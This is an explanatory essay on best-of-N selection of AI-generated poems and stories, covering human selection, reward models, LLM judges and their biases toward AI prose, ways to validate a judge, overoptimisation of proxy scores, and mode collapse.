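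Researchers can separate private taste from inconsistency by asking people to rate the same things twice. Suppose two readers' ratings correlate at 0.1, but the same reader's ratings a week apart correlate at 0.6. Then about 10% of the variation is shared taste, 50% is stable private taste, and 40% is noise.

From these numbers, we can calculate that a friend's single rating of a poem correlates at about 0.77 with that friend's settled taste. The average of 36 strangers' ratings correlates with it at only 0.37, and adding more strangers could not raise that above 0.41. The strangers' average is a good measure of what strangers like on average, which is useful to a greeting-card company. For the wedding poem, it is better to have the friend read a short list twice, a few days apart.

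### What human selection has added

Köbis and Mossink isolated the effect of human selection in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (2021). They gave the opening lines of human poems to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and had it continue each one several times. They then used either a continuation picked at random or the one people picked as the best. Participants saw an AI poem next to a human one and earned money for correctly identifying which was which.

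Participants could tell randomly chosen AI poems from human ones, but they could not reliably do so when people had picked the AI poems. The same model produced both sets, so selection alone made the difference. Passing as human is a lower standard than being liked, though, and the 830 participants in the two experiments slightly preferred human poems overall, whether or not they knew which poems came from the algorithm.

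Later models need less selection to reach a given standard. In *GPT-3 Creative Fiction* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen, who published large collections of AI poetry, estimated that finding one poem worth keeping had taken 50 to 100 poems with the largest version of GPT-2, but only three to five with GPT-3 once the prompt was right. At fifteen seconds a poem, the reading time for each poem kept falls from between 12 and 25 minutes to about one minute. These are rough estimates based on one reader's taste, and Gwern's standard may have shifted as the poems improved, but the drop is too large for a modest shift to explain.

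Some writers leave part of the selection to others. Kamome Ashizawa, a Japanese author who works with a language model, entered 101 stories for the Hoshi prize, a competition for very short science fiction, and one won a runner-up award in 2022. If each story had an independent 1% chance of a prize, 101 entries would have a 64% chance of winning at least one, so we can infer little from the win about the typical story in the batch. Still, at least one story satisfied a demanding panel. Ashizawa did the generating and editing, while the prize's readers did the work of finding the good story, much as arXiv's volunteers do when they screen large numbers of papers.

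Fatigue limits how long anyone can keep selecting. In interactive evolutionary art, a program displays a screen of pictures, a person picks the ones they like, and the program varies those to produce the next screen. Karl Sims made striking images this way in the early 1990s. FunSearch applies the same cumulative selection to programs, with an evaluator in place of the person. Takagi's (2001) survey, *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, identified human fatigue as the main obstacle and put the practical limit at ten or twenty generations with few candidates in each. Twenty screens of twenty pictures make 400 candidates, whereas FunSearch went through millions.

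One way around this is to let somebody else take over. Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2007, let visitors publish the pictures they had evolved and continue from pictures that others had published. No single person had to sit through more than a few dozen generations, yet some lineages grew much longer and ended in recognisable cars, skulls and butterflies. The visitors neither had nor needed a shared goal, because each one kept whatever looked interesting at the time. This suits exploration better than commissions, since a couple who want a poem about their wedding cannot accept whatever a chain of strangers finds interesting.

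Another way is to have the reader make fewer, larger decisions. In later experiments with poetry, Gwern had the model propose several directions for a poem, criticise and rate each one, draft the most promising and revise the draft line by line, before repeating the process. A person working like this reads a few drafts instead of hundreds, and can say what is wrong with a draft as well as whether to keep it. But the directions that the model rates poorly never become drafts, so people may never get to read a poem they would have liked.

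## Choosing an automatic judge of quality and testing it

An automatic judge can read all 1,000 wedding poems in minutes. Whether its choice is useful depends on how it scores the poems and how often those scores match readers' opinions.

### How automatic judges produce a score

The oldest automatic judges count the words a candidate shares with a reference text. BLEU, designed for machine translation, and ROUGE, designed for summaries, are both of this kind. Suppose the reference is "the sea was calm that day". The candidate "the sea was calm and grey" shares four of its six words with the reference, so the simplest such measure scores it 67%. "No wind; the boats stood still" means much the same and is arguably the better line, but it scores 17% because it shares only the word "the". *SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) points out that these measures correlate only weakly with human judgements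 of open-ended writing and suit fiction particularly badly.

Other formulas need no reference text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. If the model gives the text's N tokens the probabilities p_1 to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The Creativity Index measures how much of a text's phrasing does not appear in a huge collection of web pages. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared seven such statistics with people's ratings of 200 short stories. The Creativity Index had a correlation of only 0.07 with rated creativity, and readers slightly preferred stories with lower perplexity. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, between repetitive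 sentence structure and how detailed a story seemed.

A standard reward model reads one candidate and returns a number r. Developers fit these numbers to people's choices between pairs of candidates, using the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two candidates' scores to predict what share of people will prefer each one. Scores of 1.2 and 0.2 give 73% for the first candidate, and so do scores of 5.2 and 4.2. Scoring 1,000 poems takes 1,000 readings and is enough to rank them all, but the scores come without reasons.

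Some newer reward models write out an assessment before giving a verdict, so each verdict takes more computing time. Developers train these models on preferences too.

The last option is to prompt a general language model that hasn't been specially trained as a judge. The prompt can supply a rubric, a written list of criteria, and ask for marks, or it can show two candidates and ask which is better. The wording and layout of the prompt affect the result. When Tutone and colleagues asked a model for marks on eleven qualities at once, the marks tended to rise and fall together, so a fluent but derivative story could score well for originality. They switched to asking about each quality in a new conversation.

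Members of Inkhaven, a writing residency, publish a blog post every day for 30 days. One participant had Claude Opus 4.6 rank the posts in batches of eight, based on their titles and first 4,000 characters. The prompt asked which posts the residency's typical readers would want more of. A Bradley–Terry model then turned the rankings into a score for each post. The exercise cost $40 in total.

The participant's own post came second at first. They paid for more comparisons, hoping it would reach first place, but the post fell to tenth. A further check recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the rankings. The 19th post stayed in the top 20 in 90% of these recalculations, and the 20th in only 22%. The check used only Claude's rankings, so it could show which places were stable but not whether readers would agree with them.

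### Accuracy once the obvious faults are gone

Reward models reach about 95% accuracy on a well-known benchmark that covers safety, factual errors and following instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of that ability carries over to taste, using a benchmark without such errors called WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty models wrote responses to prompts for fiction, poetry, advertising and other kinds of writing. An automatic filter removed responses that had serious grammatical or factual errors or ignored the prompt. Trained annotators marked the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of texts entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better one and the marks differed by at least a point.

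The test has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones. Guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of judge | Models tested | Range in English | Range in Chinese | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output a number | 4 | 46.8–62.6% | 51.2–55.6% | 52.7% |
| Reward models that reason first | 3 | 56.8–81.8% | 50.3–73.3% | about 65% |
| Prompted language models | 14 | 46.4–68.7% | 42.0–62.7% | 53.9% |

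The paper's abstract compares 52.7% for standard reward models with 81.8% for those that reason before judging, but the first figure is an average and the second is the best model's score in its better language. Another reasoning model of the same size and series scored 56.8% in English. Prompted models that reason at length did no better than those that don't, and OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1%. So reasoning alone does not explain the best result, and it is unclear what does.

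The average for standard reward models is also uncertain. The published results show two of the four models with identical scores in seven of the eight English genres and the same English average, which looks like a copying error. Even so, none of the four scored above 62.6% in either language, far below what such models score when there are mistakes to find.

Ying and colleagues also report that scores vary widely between genres. One reward model scored 61.5% on Chinese role-playing but 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But almost every score for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one eleventh, which suggests that the genre had only eleven pairs and that the model got two of them right. Random guessing would score that low about 3% of the time, so a few such scores are likely by chance across 21 models and eight genres in two languages.

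In English, 13 of the 14 prompted models chose the worse script more often than the better one, while none scored below 50% on poetry. Luck does not explain this shared pattern, but a few unusual pairs could, because all the models judged the same two dozen or so scripts.

Results were similar for everyday requests. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, collected 10,794 comparisons that users of a public website made between two models' answers to creative or practical questions. Seven reward models scored from 59.0% to 84.1% on a benchmark where most answers were either correct or incorrect, but only from 60.0% to 68.7% on the users' preferences. A model's skill at recognising correct answers was therefore a poor guide to how well it would predict taste.

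Part of the difficulty is that users want different things. Two annotators looked again at 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them. Some users chose long, detailed answers and others chose short, direct ones, so no single score could match both preferences.

Disagreement among readers limits how often a judge can agree with them. Suppose a share m of readers prefer the more popular of two texts. A judge that always picks the more popular text agrees with a randomly chosen reader with probability m, while two randomly chosen readers agree with each other with probability m² + (1 − m)². If m is 70%, the judge agrees with a reader 70% of the time, but two readers agree only 58% of the time. A judge can therefore agree with readers more often than they agree with one another without having better taste than any of them.

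If two readers agree on a share a of all pairs, the accuracy of the best possible judge lies somewhere between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The lower value applies if readers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper value applies if every pair splits them in the same proportion. For the trained writers, who agreed on about 70% of passages, the limit is between 70% and 82%. For general readers, who agreed on 54%, it is between 54% and 64%. Jia and colleagues cite agreement of 70 to 80% between people labelling preferences. If that figure applies to their data, the best possible judge would score between 70% and 89%, so even their top reward model probably had room to improve.

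An automatic judge can do much better when it is told whose taste to apply. Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o study each pair of answers and write criteria that would favour one or the other. GPT-4.1 then picked the favoured answer 95.7% of the time when the criteria favoured the one the user had chosen, and 89.3% when they favoured the one the user had rejected. But GPT-4o had seen both answers when it wrote the criteria, so they nearly revealed which answer to pick. A couple who ask for a short, funny poem without sunsets cannot know in advance which of those wishes will separate the best poem from the second best.

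Criteria can still greatly change how models rank. A standard reward model ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among twelve language models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last. Jia and colleagues' own judge ranked the same models on how concise and readable their answers were, and it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and DeepSeek-R1 last.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on a task closer to best-of-N, in which they pick the best of four stories written from the same premise. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-4o was the best existing judge, at 66.3%. Several reward models did worse than guessing, and one scored 14.9%, so it systematically favoured stories the benchmark counted as worse.

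The researchers then trained their own judge on about 100,000 pairs of stories. For some pairs they used the number of readers each story had online. For others they had a model damage a human story, for instance by rewriting only its ending, and taught the judge to prefer the original. Training raised the judge's score from 53.5%, the score of the starting model Qwen3-8B, to 75.0%.

That is a large gain for a small model, but language models helped produce this benchmark's answers. Four models ranked the AI-written stories, then people checked the results and ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. A checker may let a plausible ranking stand, so the benchmark probably favors judges that rank stories as other language models do.

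### Bias towards AI text

A group of 115 people and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, both marked Tutone and colleagues' 200 stories from 1 to 5, so their judgements can be compared directly. Reddit users had written 100 of the stories and five recent models the other 100, but the judges were not told which were which. The table shows the average marks for four of the eleven qualities.

| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, AI stories |
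|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People saw little difference, and their preference for the AI stories was statistically clear only for authenticity and elaboration. Llama gave the AI stories higher marks on all eleven qualities.

Llama gave every AI story the top score of 5 for creativity, whichever model had written it. For someone choosing among AI stories, this is a bigger problem than the bias. Best-of-100 with that judge would leave all 100 stories tied, so the choice among them would be random.

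Llama's marks for the human stories varied more but still matched people's rankings poorly. The rank correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of this mismatch comes from noise in the human ratings, since each story had only about two. If two people's ratings of the same stories correlate at 0.2, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that even a perfect judge of shared taste would correlate at only about 0.6 with the average of two ratings.

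Translation may also have blurred the comparison. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in both languages. Google's Gemini had translated the human stories into Italian, so some readers may have been rating machine translations.

*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in drafts of scientific literature reviews. These are partly checkable, since they must cite the right papers, but their value also depends on how well they organise a field. Researchers who had written AI papers compared anonymous drafts on topics they knew. When they chose a winner between a human draft and an AI draft, they picked the AI draft only 23% of the time.

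The study converted the comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Experts' verdicts on overall usefulness gave human drafts 1,669 points and GPT-5.2, the best AI system, 1,449, which implies that the human draft should win about 78% of the time. With Qwen3-235B, a large open model, as the judge, human drafts received 310 points and GPT-5.2 received 2,490. Those ratings imply that a human draft would win about once in 280,000 comparisons. A sample of 500 comparisons cannot support odds that extreme, but the direction is clear, because the judge's ratings put human drafts eighth out of ten.

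The judge did far better at ranking the AI systems against one another. With the human drafts excluded, its ranking of the nine systems matched the experts' except for two swaps between adjacent systems. A judge biased towards AI text can therefore still choose well among AI candidates. But this result does not show that the judge can find the best of many drafts from a single system, because those drafts usually differ less than drafts from different systems.

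Xia and colleagues also found that existing judges did worse when the preferred story was written by a human and its rivals by AI. But AI judges have favoured writing labelled as human, by an even wider margin than people did. Hiding the authors' names removes the effect of the label but not any bias towards AI prose.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that model judges give too much weight to fluency and formatting. A judge may also favour text that resembles its own output. Either bias would fit these results, and both are a problem for a user who wants fresh writing, because they lead the judge to prefer the kind of prose that models already produce most readily.

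### The case for model judges

Even a weak judge can be useful if it reads everything. Suppose that quality and the judge's scores both follow bell curves and correlate at ρ. The chance that the judge picks the better of two random candidates is then

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

where arcsin gives an angle in radians. If two general readers' ratings correlate at 0.1, one reader's ratings correlate at √0.1, or about 0.32, with the quality that readers see in common. That reader would pick the better of two poems about 60% of the time. A model that is right 60% of the time is therefore as informative as one such reader, and it can read 1,000 poems for much less money.

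Benchmarks often leave out pairs of nearly equal quality, so a judge's accuracy on an ordinary batch of poems will be lower than the published figure. Asking the same model many times repeats whatever bias it has, so it is no substitute for averaging many readers, which cancels out much of their individual taste.

Wang and Zhou make a more ambitious case for model judges. Their system, SAGE, had GPT-5-mini mark 100 short stories on twelve qualities, such as moral reflection and how precisely a story describes emotions. The model reviewed its marks over five rounds for bias and missing evidence. The fifty stories by canonical authors such as Kafka and Woolf averaged 4.02, the thirty from pulp magazines averaged 3.85, and the twenty by AI averaged 2.83, so this judge showed no general preference for AI writing.

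SAGE was also very consistent. A second evaluator came within half a point of the first more than 94% of the time. However, both evaluators were GPT-5-mini, and according to the paper's appendix, the second received the first's output. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the figure measures agreement between two models, not with human experts. They also report that 98.8% of marks hardly changed between the fourth and fifth rounds. But in the fourth round the model was told to adjust its confidence and not its marks, and in the fifth it was mainly asked to confirm the marks, so they were likely to be stable whatever their quality.

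Another test in the same study gives more reason for doubt. The model marked each story once from the text alone and once from only the title and author, and the marks averaged 3.74 and 3.72. Wang and Zhou think this may show that close reading and critical reputation lead to the same verdict. But GPT-5-mini was probably trained on "The Metamorphosis" and a great deal of criticism of it, so it may have been recalling the story's reputation both times, which it couldn't do with a new poem. The AI stories also came from older open models, and the researchers had deliberately included some that people rated poorly.

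Model judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, because they can share an error. Averaging their scores will not correct it, just as averaging a hundred readings from a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high will not give the right weight. In Zhao and colleagues' study, two different models agreed with each other on overall usefulness 75% of the time, but the main judge agreed with experts only 61% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time, so they shared a standard that the models were missing.

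Giving the judge examples of that standard helped. Zhao and colleagues added a few earlier expert verdicts on drafts with a similar topic or structure to the prompt, along with research suggestions from human drafts. By their calculation, the correlation between the judge's ranking and the experts' ranking on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79. Examples chosen at random helped less. This is probably the easiest improvement for someone who already has a few dozen human verdicts, and it doesn't require training the judge.

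### Validating a judge before relying on it

Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may do better. A published score would still not settle whether a judge suits a particular task, since accuracy depends on the genre, the readers and the candidates. A user can test a judge directly:

1. Collect human verdicts on pairs of candidates from the generator that will do the job. Use some pairs to improve the prompt and keep the rest for measuring accuracy. With 200 held-out pairs, a measured accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.
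2. Show the judge every pair in both orders. If it picks the first text each time, its verdict reflects position and not quality, so count that pair as a tie.
3. Add some human texts without labels. If readers choose the AI text in 50 of 100 mixed pairs and the judge chooses it in 85, the judge is rewarding something that readers don't value.
4. Work out the accuracy for each genre separately. With 25 pairs in a genre, the margin of error is about 20 points, and 100 pairs reduce it to about 10.
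5. Have at least two people judge each pair, and use their rate of agreement to calculate the range for the best possible judge. An accuracy of 62% is poor if experts agree 86% of the time, but close to the limit if readers agree 54% of the time.
6. Let the judge choose from real batches, then ask new readers to compare each choice with a random candidate from the same batch, without saying which is which.

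The items in each pair in the first step need to be as similar to each other as the real candidates will be. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on picking the correct summary of an article from several options. GPT-4 was right every time when the wrong options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. GPT-4 is now an old model, and summaries can be right or wrong in a way that poems can't. But a thousand poems from one model are also likely to differ in subtle ways, and a judge that does well on obviously different pairs may still be unable to rank them.

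The last step can reveal problems that the others miss, because it tests the candidates the judge picks. A judge may be right about most poems but greatly overrate a few that end with a grand statement about love. Those few would hardly affect its accuracy on random pairs, yet in a batch of 1,000 they could take all the top places. If the judge's choices win 60 of 100 comparisons with random candidates, they are probably better, since a judge with no skill would do that well only about 3% of the time. If they win 50, generating one poem would probably have worked as well as choosing from 1,000.

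Xia and colleagues ran a similar check on their story judge. A model wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and people ranked all 16 before the researchers compared the judges' choices. The new judge's pick was worse than a rival judge's in fewer than 30% of cases. That comparison shows which judge to use, but comparing the judges with a random choice among the 16 would also have shown how much any of them improved the selection.

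## How many candidates to draw, and how different they must be

Once a judge has passed its checks, the user still has to decide how many poems to give it. A larger batch helps, but usually much less than a slightly better judge would.

### What an imperfect judge gains from a larger batch

Let us measure each poem's quality in standard deviations from the model's average, so that an average poem is at 0 and about one in six is above 1, and put the judge's scores on the same kind of scale. Suppose that quality and score are jointly normal with correlation ρ. This means that both follow bell curves and that a poem with score s has an expected quality of ρ × s. Best-of-N takes the highest score. If m(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a bell curve, then

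expected gain = ρ × m(N)

The table gives the gain for four judges. A judge with ρ = 1 makes no mistakes, so the last column is m(N) itself.

| Candidates | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 2.59 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.93 | 3.08 | 3.85 |

Choosing from ten candidates with a judge at ρ = 0.5 gains as much as choosing from 10,000 with a judge at ρ = 0.2. In both cases, the chosen poem would beat a newly generated one about 71% of the time. On random pairs, the first judge picks the better poem 67% of the time and the second 56%, so eleven points of accuracy make up for a thousandfold difference in the number of candidates.

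The gain also grows very slowly with N. Doubling what ten candidates give takes nearly 600 of them, whoever the judge is.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reach an equivalent result for a judge whose score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Suppose the noise has three times the variance of quality, which makes ρ = 0.5. The highest-scoring of ten poems will then score about 3.1 points above average, but its quality will be only 0.77 points above average, and the other three-quarters of its lead will be noise. The winning score is therefore a poor estimate of the winner's quality, even when the choice was sensible.

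ρ must be measured on candidates that one generator wrote for one request. The gain is expressed in standard deviations of those candidates' quality. If the generator's best poem is only slightly better than its worst, even a gain of three standard deviations is a small improvement.

### When the highest score is a mistake

The bell curve is a convenient assumption, and it matters most at the top of the range. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary candidates hardly affects the result. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from a formula that makes this explicit:

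V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du

Here V(N) is the expected quality of the chosen candidate, and Q(u) is the average quality of candidates ranked at position u by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. As N grows, the factor N × u^(N−1) puts nearly all the weight on positions close to 1. Drawing more candidates can therefore lower expected quality only if, somewhere in the ranking, higher-scoring candidates are worse on average than lower-scoring ones.

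Whether it starts to fall depends on the judge's errors. Suppose half the poems are good and deserve a score of 1, the other half are bad and deserve 0, and the judge adds a random error to each score. The table shows the chance that a poem with a given score is good, for three kinds of error. Large errors are rarest under the normal distribution and most common in the last column, where the likelihood of an error e is proportional to 1/(1 + e²).

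| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 50.5% |

With normal errors, an error of ten points is so much rarer than an error of nine that a poem scoring 10 is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, each extra point makes an error rarer by the same factor, so all scores above 1 are equally strong evidence that a poem is good. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is nearly as likely as an error of 99, so a poem scoring 100 is about as likely to be bad as good.

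Gui and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose quality has an upper limit and the errors do not depend on quality. As N grows, best-of-N approaches that limit if the errors are normal, levels off below it if they are Laplace, and eventually falls back to the quality of a random draw if they are heavy-tailed.

Even normally distributed errors can mislead selection if they are larger for bad candidates. If a judge scores competent poems consistently but incoherent ones erratically, it will give its top score to an incoherent poem when the batch is large enough. Choosing the top-scoring poem can then be worse than choosing at random. In one of the simulations where this happened, the judge's ranking accuracy was still 83%, which would look respectable on a benchmark.

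On real data, such failures were rare. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average, and all six were in programming. With one reward model, correctness peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 percentage points lower at 32. Three others reduced correctness as soon as they had more than one candidate to choose from. A programmer can avoid this by using tests instead of a reward model to choose between candidates.

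None of the five tasks involved taste, and 32 candidates are too few to reliably reveal a rare fault. If a judge wildly overrates one poem in a thousand, at least one such poem will appear in about 3% of batches of 32 and 63% of batches of 1,000. A judge may therefore behave differently on large batches than it did in tests on small ones.

When the quality of some candidates is already known, Gui and colleagues suggest using half of them to find the number of candidates beyond which quality stops rising, and the other half to check that stopping there helps. In the six bad combinations, this limit raised correctness by about 9 percentage points compared with always using 32 candidates.

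### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation means pushing a judge's score up until true quality stops rising or falls. Gao and colleagues measured it in 2022. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its judgements. Each small model then chose among up to 60,000 candidates, and the large model scored the choices. As the number of candidates grew, the large model's scores rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

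For best-of-N, the quality gained fits a simple curve:

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

The expression under the root measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the model would normally produce. It is 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for 100, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.2 for 10,000. The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β).

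With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at about 150 candidates. It is 0.83 for ten candidates, 1.00 for 100, 0.95 for 1,000 and 0.81 for 10,000, so choosing from 10,000 poems would yield a slightly worse one than choosing from ten.

Gao and colleagues chose the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000, which is good evidence for it within their experiment. They also found that larger reward models and more training data improved the choices. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so a couple's verdicts on a few dozen poems would not be enough to train one in this way.

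Under independent normal noise, every extra candidate helps at least a little, so the small models' errors must have been of some other kind for quality to fall. However, the experiment also used a reward model as its standard of quality, and all the models came from the GPT-3 era. It shows that overoptimisation happens and what shape it takes, but we can't use it to work out how many poems to draw today.

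*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives ln N − (N − 1)/N as an upper bound on the distance. If a model writes the same poem every time, choosing the best of 1,000 changes nothing, so the true distance is zero, although the formula gives 5.9.

### Good candidates that the judge does not pick

In *Large Language Monkeys*, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among those drawn, kept rising after the accuracy of methods for choosing an answer had levelled off. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the difference between coverage and that accuracy the identifiability gap. They analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 mathematics problems. At least one answer was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%, and voting had nearly reached that level after 64 draws.

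Their recommendation to stop after a few dozen draws is sound for voting, which can only return the model's most common answer. It doesn't apply to poems, because no two are the same and there are no repeated answers to count. As Bay and Yearick say, the ceiling for a reward model depends on how well it ranks the candidates, and lies between the ceiling for voting and full coverage. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that extra samples alone cannot supply the information needed to recognise a good candidate. That information has to come from another source, such as a test or a well-informed reviewer.

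Bay and Yearick also calculate an "effective number of samples" for measuring a model's average score, not for choosing an answer. Problems differed so much in difficulty that 10,000 draws per problem were worth only about two independent ones for estimating that average. Anyone comparing two poetry generators should likewise give them many different requests and draw a few poems for each.

Finding the best of several candidates is harder than comparing two. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested model judges on the work of AI research agents. Judges did worse when they had to score a verified piece of work above four to seven flawed alternatives than when they compared it with one alternative at a time. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a judge with an independent 90% chance of being right against each of five rivals will put the best candidate first only 59% of the time.

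One response is to have the judge pick a good subset of the candidates instead of the single best one. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026), a study of idea generation by AI scientists, argues that this can be more accurate. The argument assumes that wider gaps in quality are easier to judge, so it holds when the gap between the worst idea kept and the best idea rejected is wider than the gap between the best idea and the runner-up.

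A short list also lets a better judge make the final choice. Suppose a model's scores correlate with quality at 0.3, a reader's correlate at 0.6, and their errors are unrelated.

| Who chooses | Poems the reader reads | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from 1,000 | 0 | 0.97 |
| The reader, from 20 random poems | 20 | 1.12 |
| The reader, from the model's top 20 of 1,000 | 20 | about 1.8 |
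| The reader, from all 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.94 |

Spending five minutes on the short list gives nearly as good a result as spending four hours on the whole pile. By this arithmetic, making a short list is the best use of a weak judge, provided that the model and the reader don't make the same mistakes.

### Hard requests and the least bad answer

Best-of-N always returns a candidate, even if all of them are poor. A reward model trained on comparisons makes this worse because it learns only which of two responses is better, not whether either is good enough. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, find that this risk grows with batch size on hard prompts. In their experiment, the number of false acceptances, where the system accepts a response that fails a minimum standard, more than doubled as the batch grew from one candidate to 32.

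The reason is the same as for faulty tests. Suppose a model cannot write an acceptable villanelle (a 19-line form with two repeated lines), and the judge mistakes 2% of its attempts for good ones. If the model writes 32, the judge has a 48% chance of accepting at least one.

Rho and Lee's remedy is to let the people who supply the comparisons reject all the options. A reward model trained on these choices scores a response above zero if people would rather have it than nothing. The system then draws candidates in small batches and stops when one clears a threshold. If none does, it can decline to answer or pass the request to a person. With a strict threshold, this cut false acceptances by 70%. In a test based on film reviews, a looser threshold cut the time taken by more than 22% on average.

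*ROC-N-Reroll* proves that, with an imperfect checker and a fixed amount of computing, drawing until a candidate passes a threshold gives better results than best-of-N, and confirms this on mathematics problems. A threshold is also useful for the wedding poem because, if no candidate passes, the couple learn before the wedding that the model has nothing good to offer.

### Best-of-N in fiction

There is also evidence that best-of-N works for stories. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, wrote several short stories for each prompt. Each model then compared every pair of its own stories for that prompt and kept the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with five others written for the same prompt.

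The stories won more than half of these comparisons even when chosen from only two candidates. Their win rate rose with every increase in N, and the larger model gained more than the smaller one at each N. Motwani and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise a better story than it can reliably write, and they then use its judgements for training.

The arithmetic predicts a rising curve for any judge with a positive ρ, as long as its errors at the top are not too bad. With ρ = 0.3, the chosen story would beat a random one about 55% of the time when N is 2 and 65% when N is 16, so a steady rise does not require a very good judge. The rise does show that these models' preferences among their own stories overlap with GPT-5.2's, which is evidence against the view that model judges can't tell one AI story from another.

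It is less clear that people would have agreed with the referee. In other studies, model judges agreed with one another more than with experts, and a shared bias toward polished, familiar prose would produce the same rising curve. The three professional annotators in this study compared stories from the model before and after training, so they did not test best-of-N. Repeating the experiment with human referees would take little work, since they would only need to read the chosen stories.

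Comparing every pair takes much more compute as the batch grows, so Motwani and colleagues suggest tournaments for larger batches. Their results don't show whether a decline occurs in much larger ones.

### Why similar candidates waste a good judge

The calculations so far assume that the candidates are independent, but a thousand poems from one prompt are often variations on one idea, such as comparing love to a lighthouse. The quality of that idea affects every poem, so if it is tired, the judge can only choose the poem that handles it best.

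Suppose that the qualities of any two candidates in a batch correlate at r. We can split each poem's quality into a part that the whole batch shares, with a share r of the variance, and a part of its own, with the remaining 1 − r. Selection cannot improve the shared part. The poems' own parts have a standard deviation of √(1 − r), so the gain becomes

expected gain = ρ × √(1 − r) × m(N)

where ρ is now the judge's correlation with quality inside the batch. If r is 0.75, the gain is half what it would be with independent candidates. With a perfect judge, 1,000 such poems gain 1.62, about the same as 12 independent ones.

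The loss is greater with an imperfect judge, because ρ also falls when the candidates differ less. The judge whose noise has three times the variance of quality has ρ = 0.5 among independent poems. If r is 0.75 and the noise stays the same, the gain from 1,000 poems drops from 1.62 to 0.45, only slightly more than the 0.42 from three independent poems.

The best way to recover the loss is to vary what the batch has in common. Suppose that the shared three-quarters comes entirely from the central idea, and that the generator writes 50 poems on each of 20 ideas. A perfect judge who picks the best idea, and then the best poem on it, gains

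√0.75 × 1.87 + √0.25 × 2.25 ≈ 2.74

where 1.87 and 2.25 are the values of m(N) for 20 and 50. The number of poems is still 1,000, but the gain is 69% higher.

### Mode collapse

Language models now produce less variety than their random sampling would suggest. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes how models lose diversity after developers train them on human preferences. Some models, for example, write in rhyme even when the user has asked for unrhymed verse. The problem persists because this training usually improves each individual output, and users notice the sameness only when they read many outputs.

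Raising the temperature does little to make the candidates more varied. If a model begins a poem one way with a probability of 99% and another way with 1%, the first opening still has a probability of about 91% at a temperature of 2, and the rest of the poem may be incoherent at that setting.

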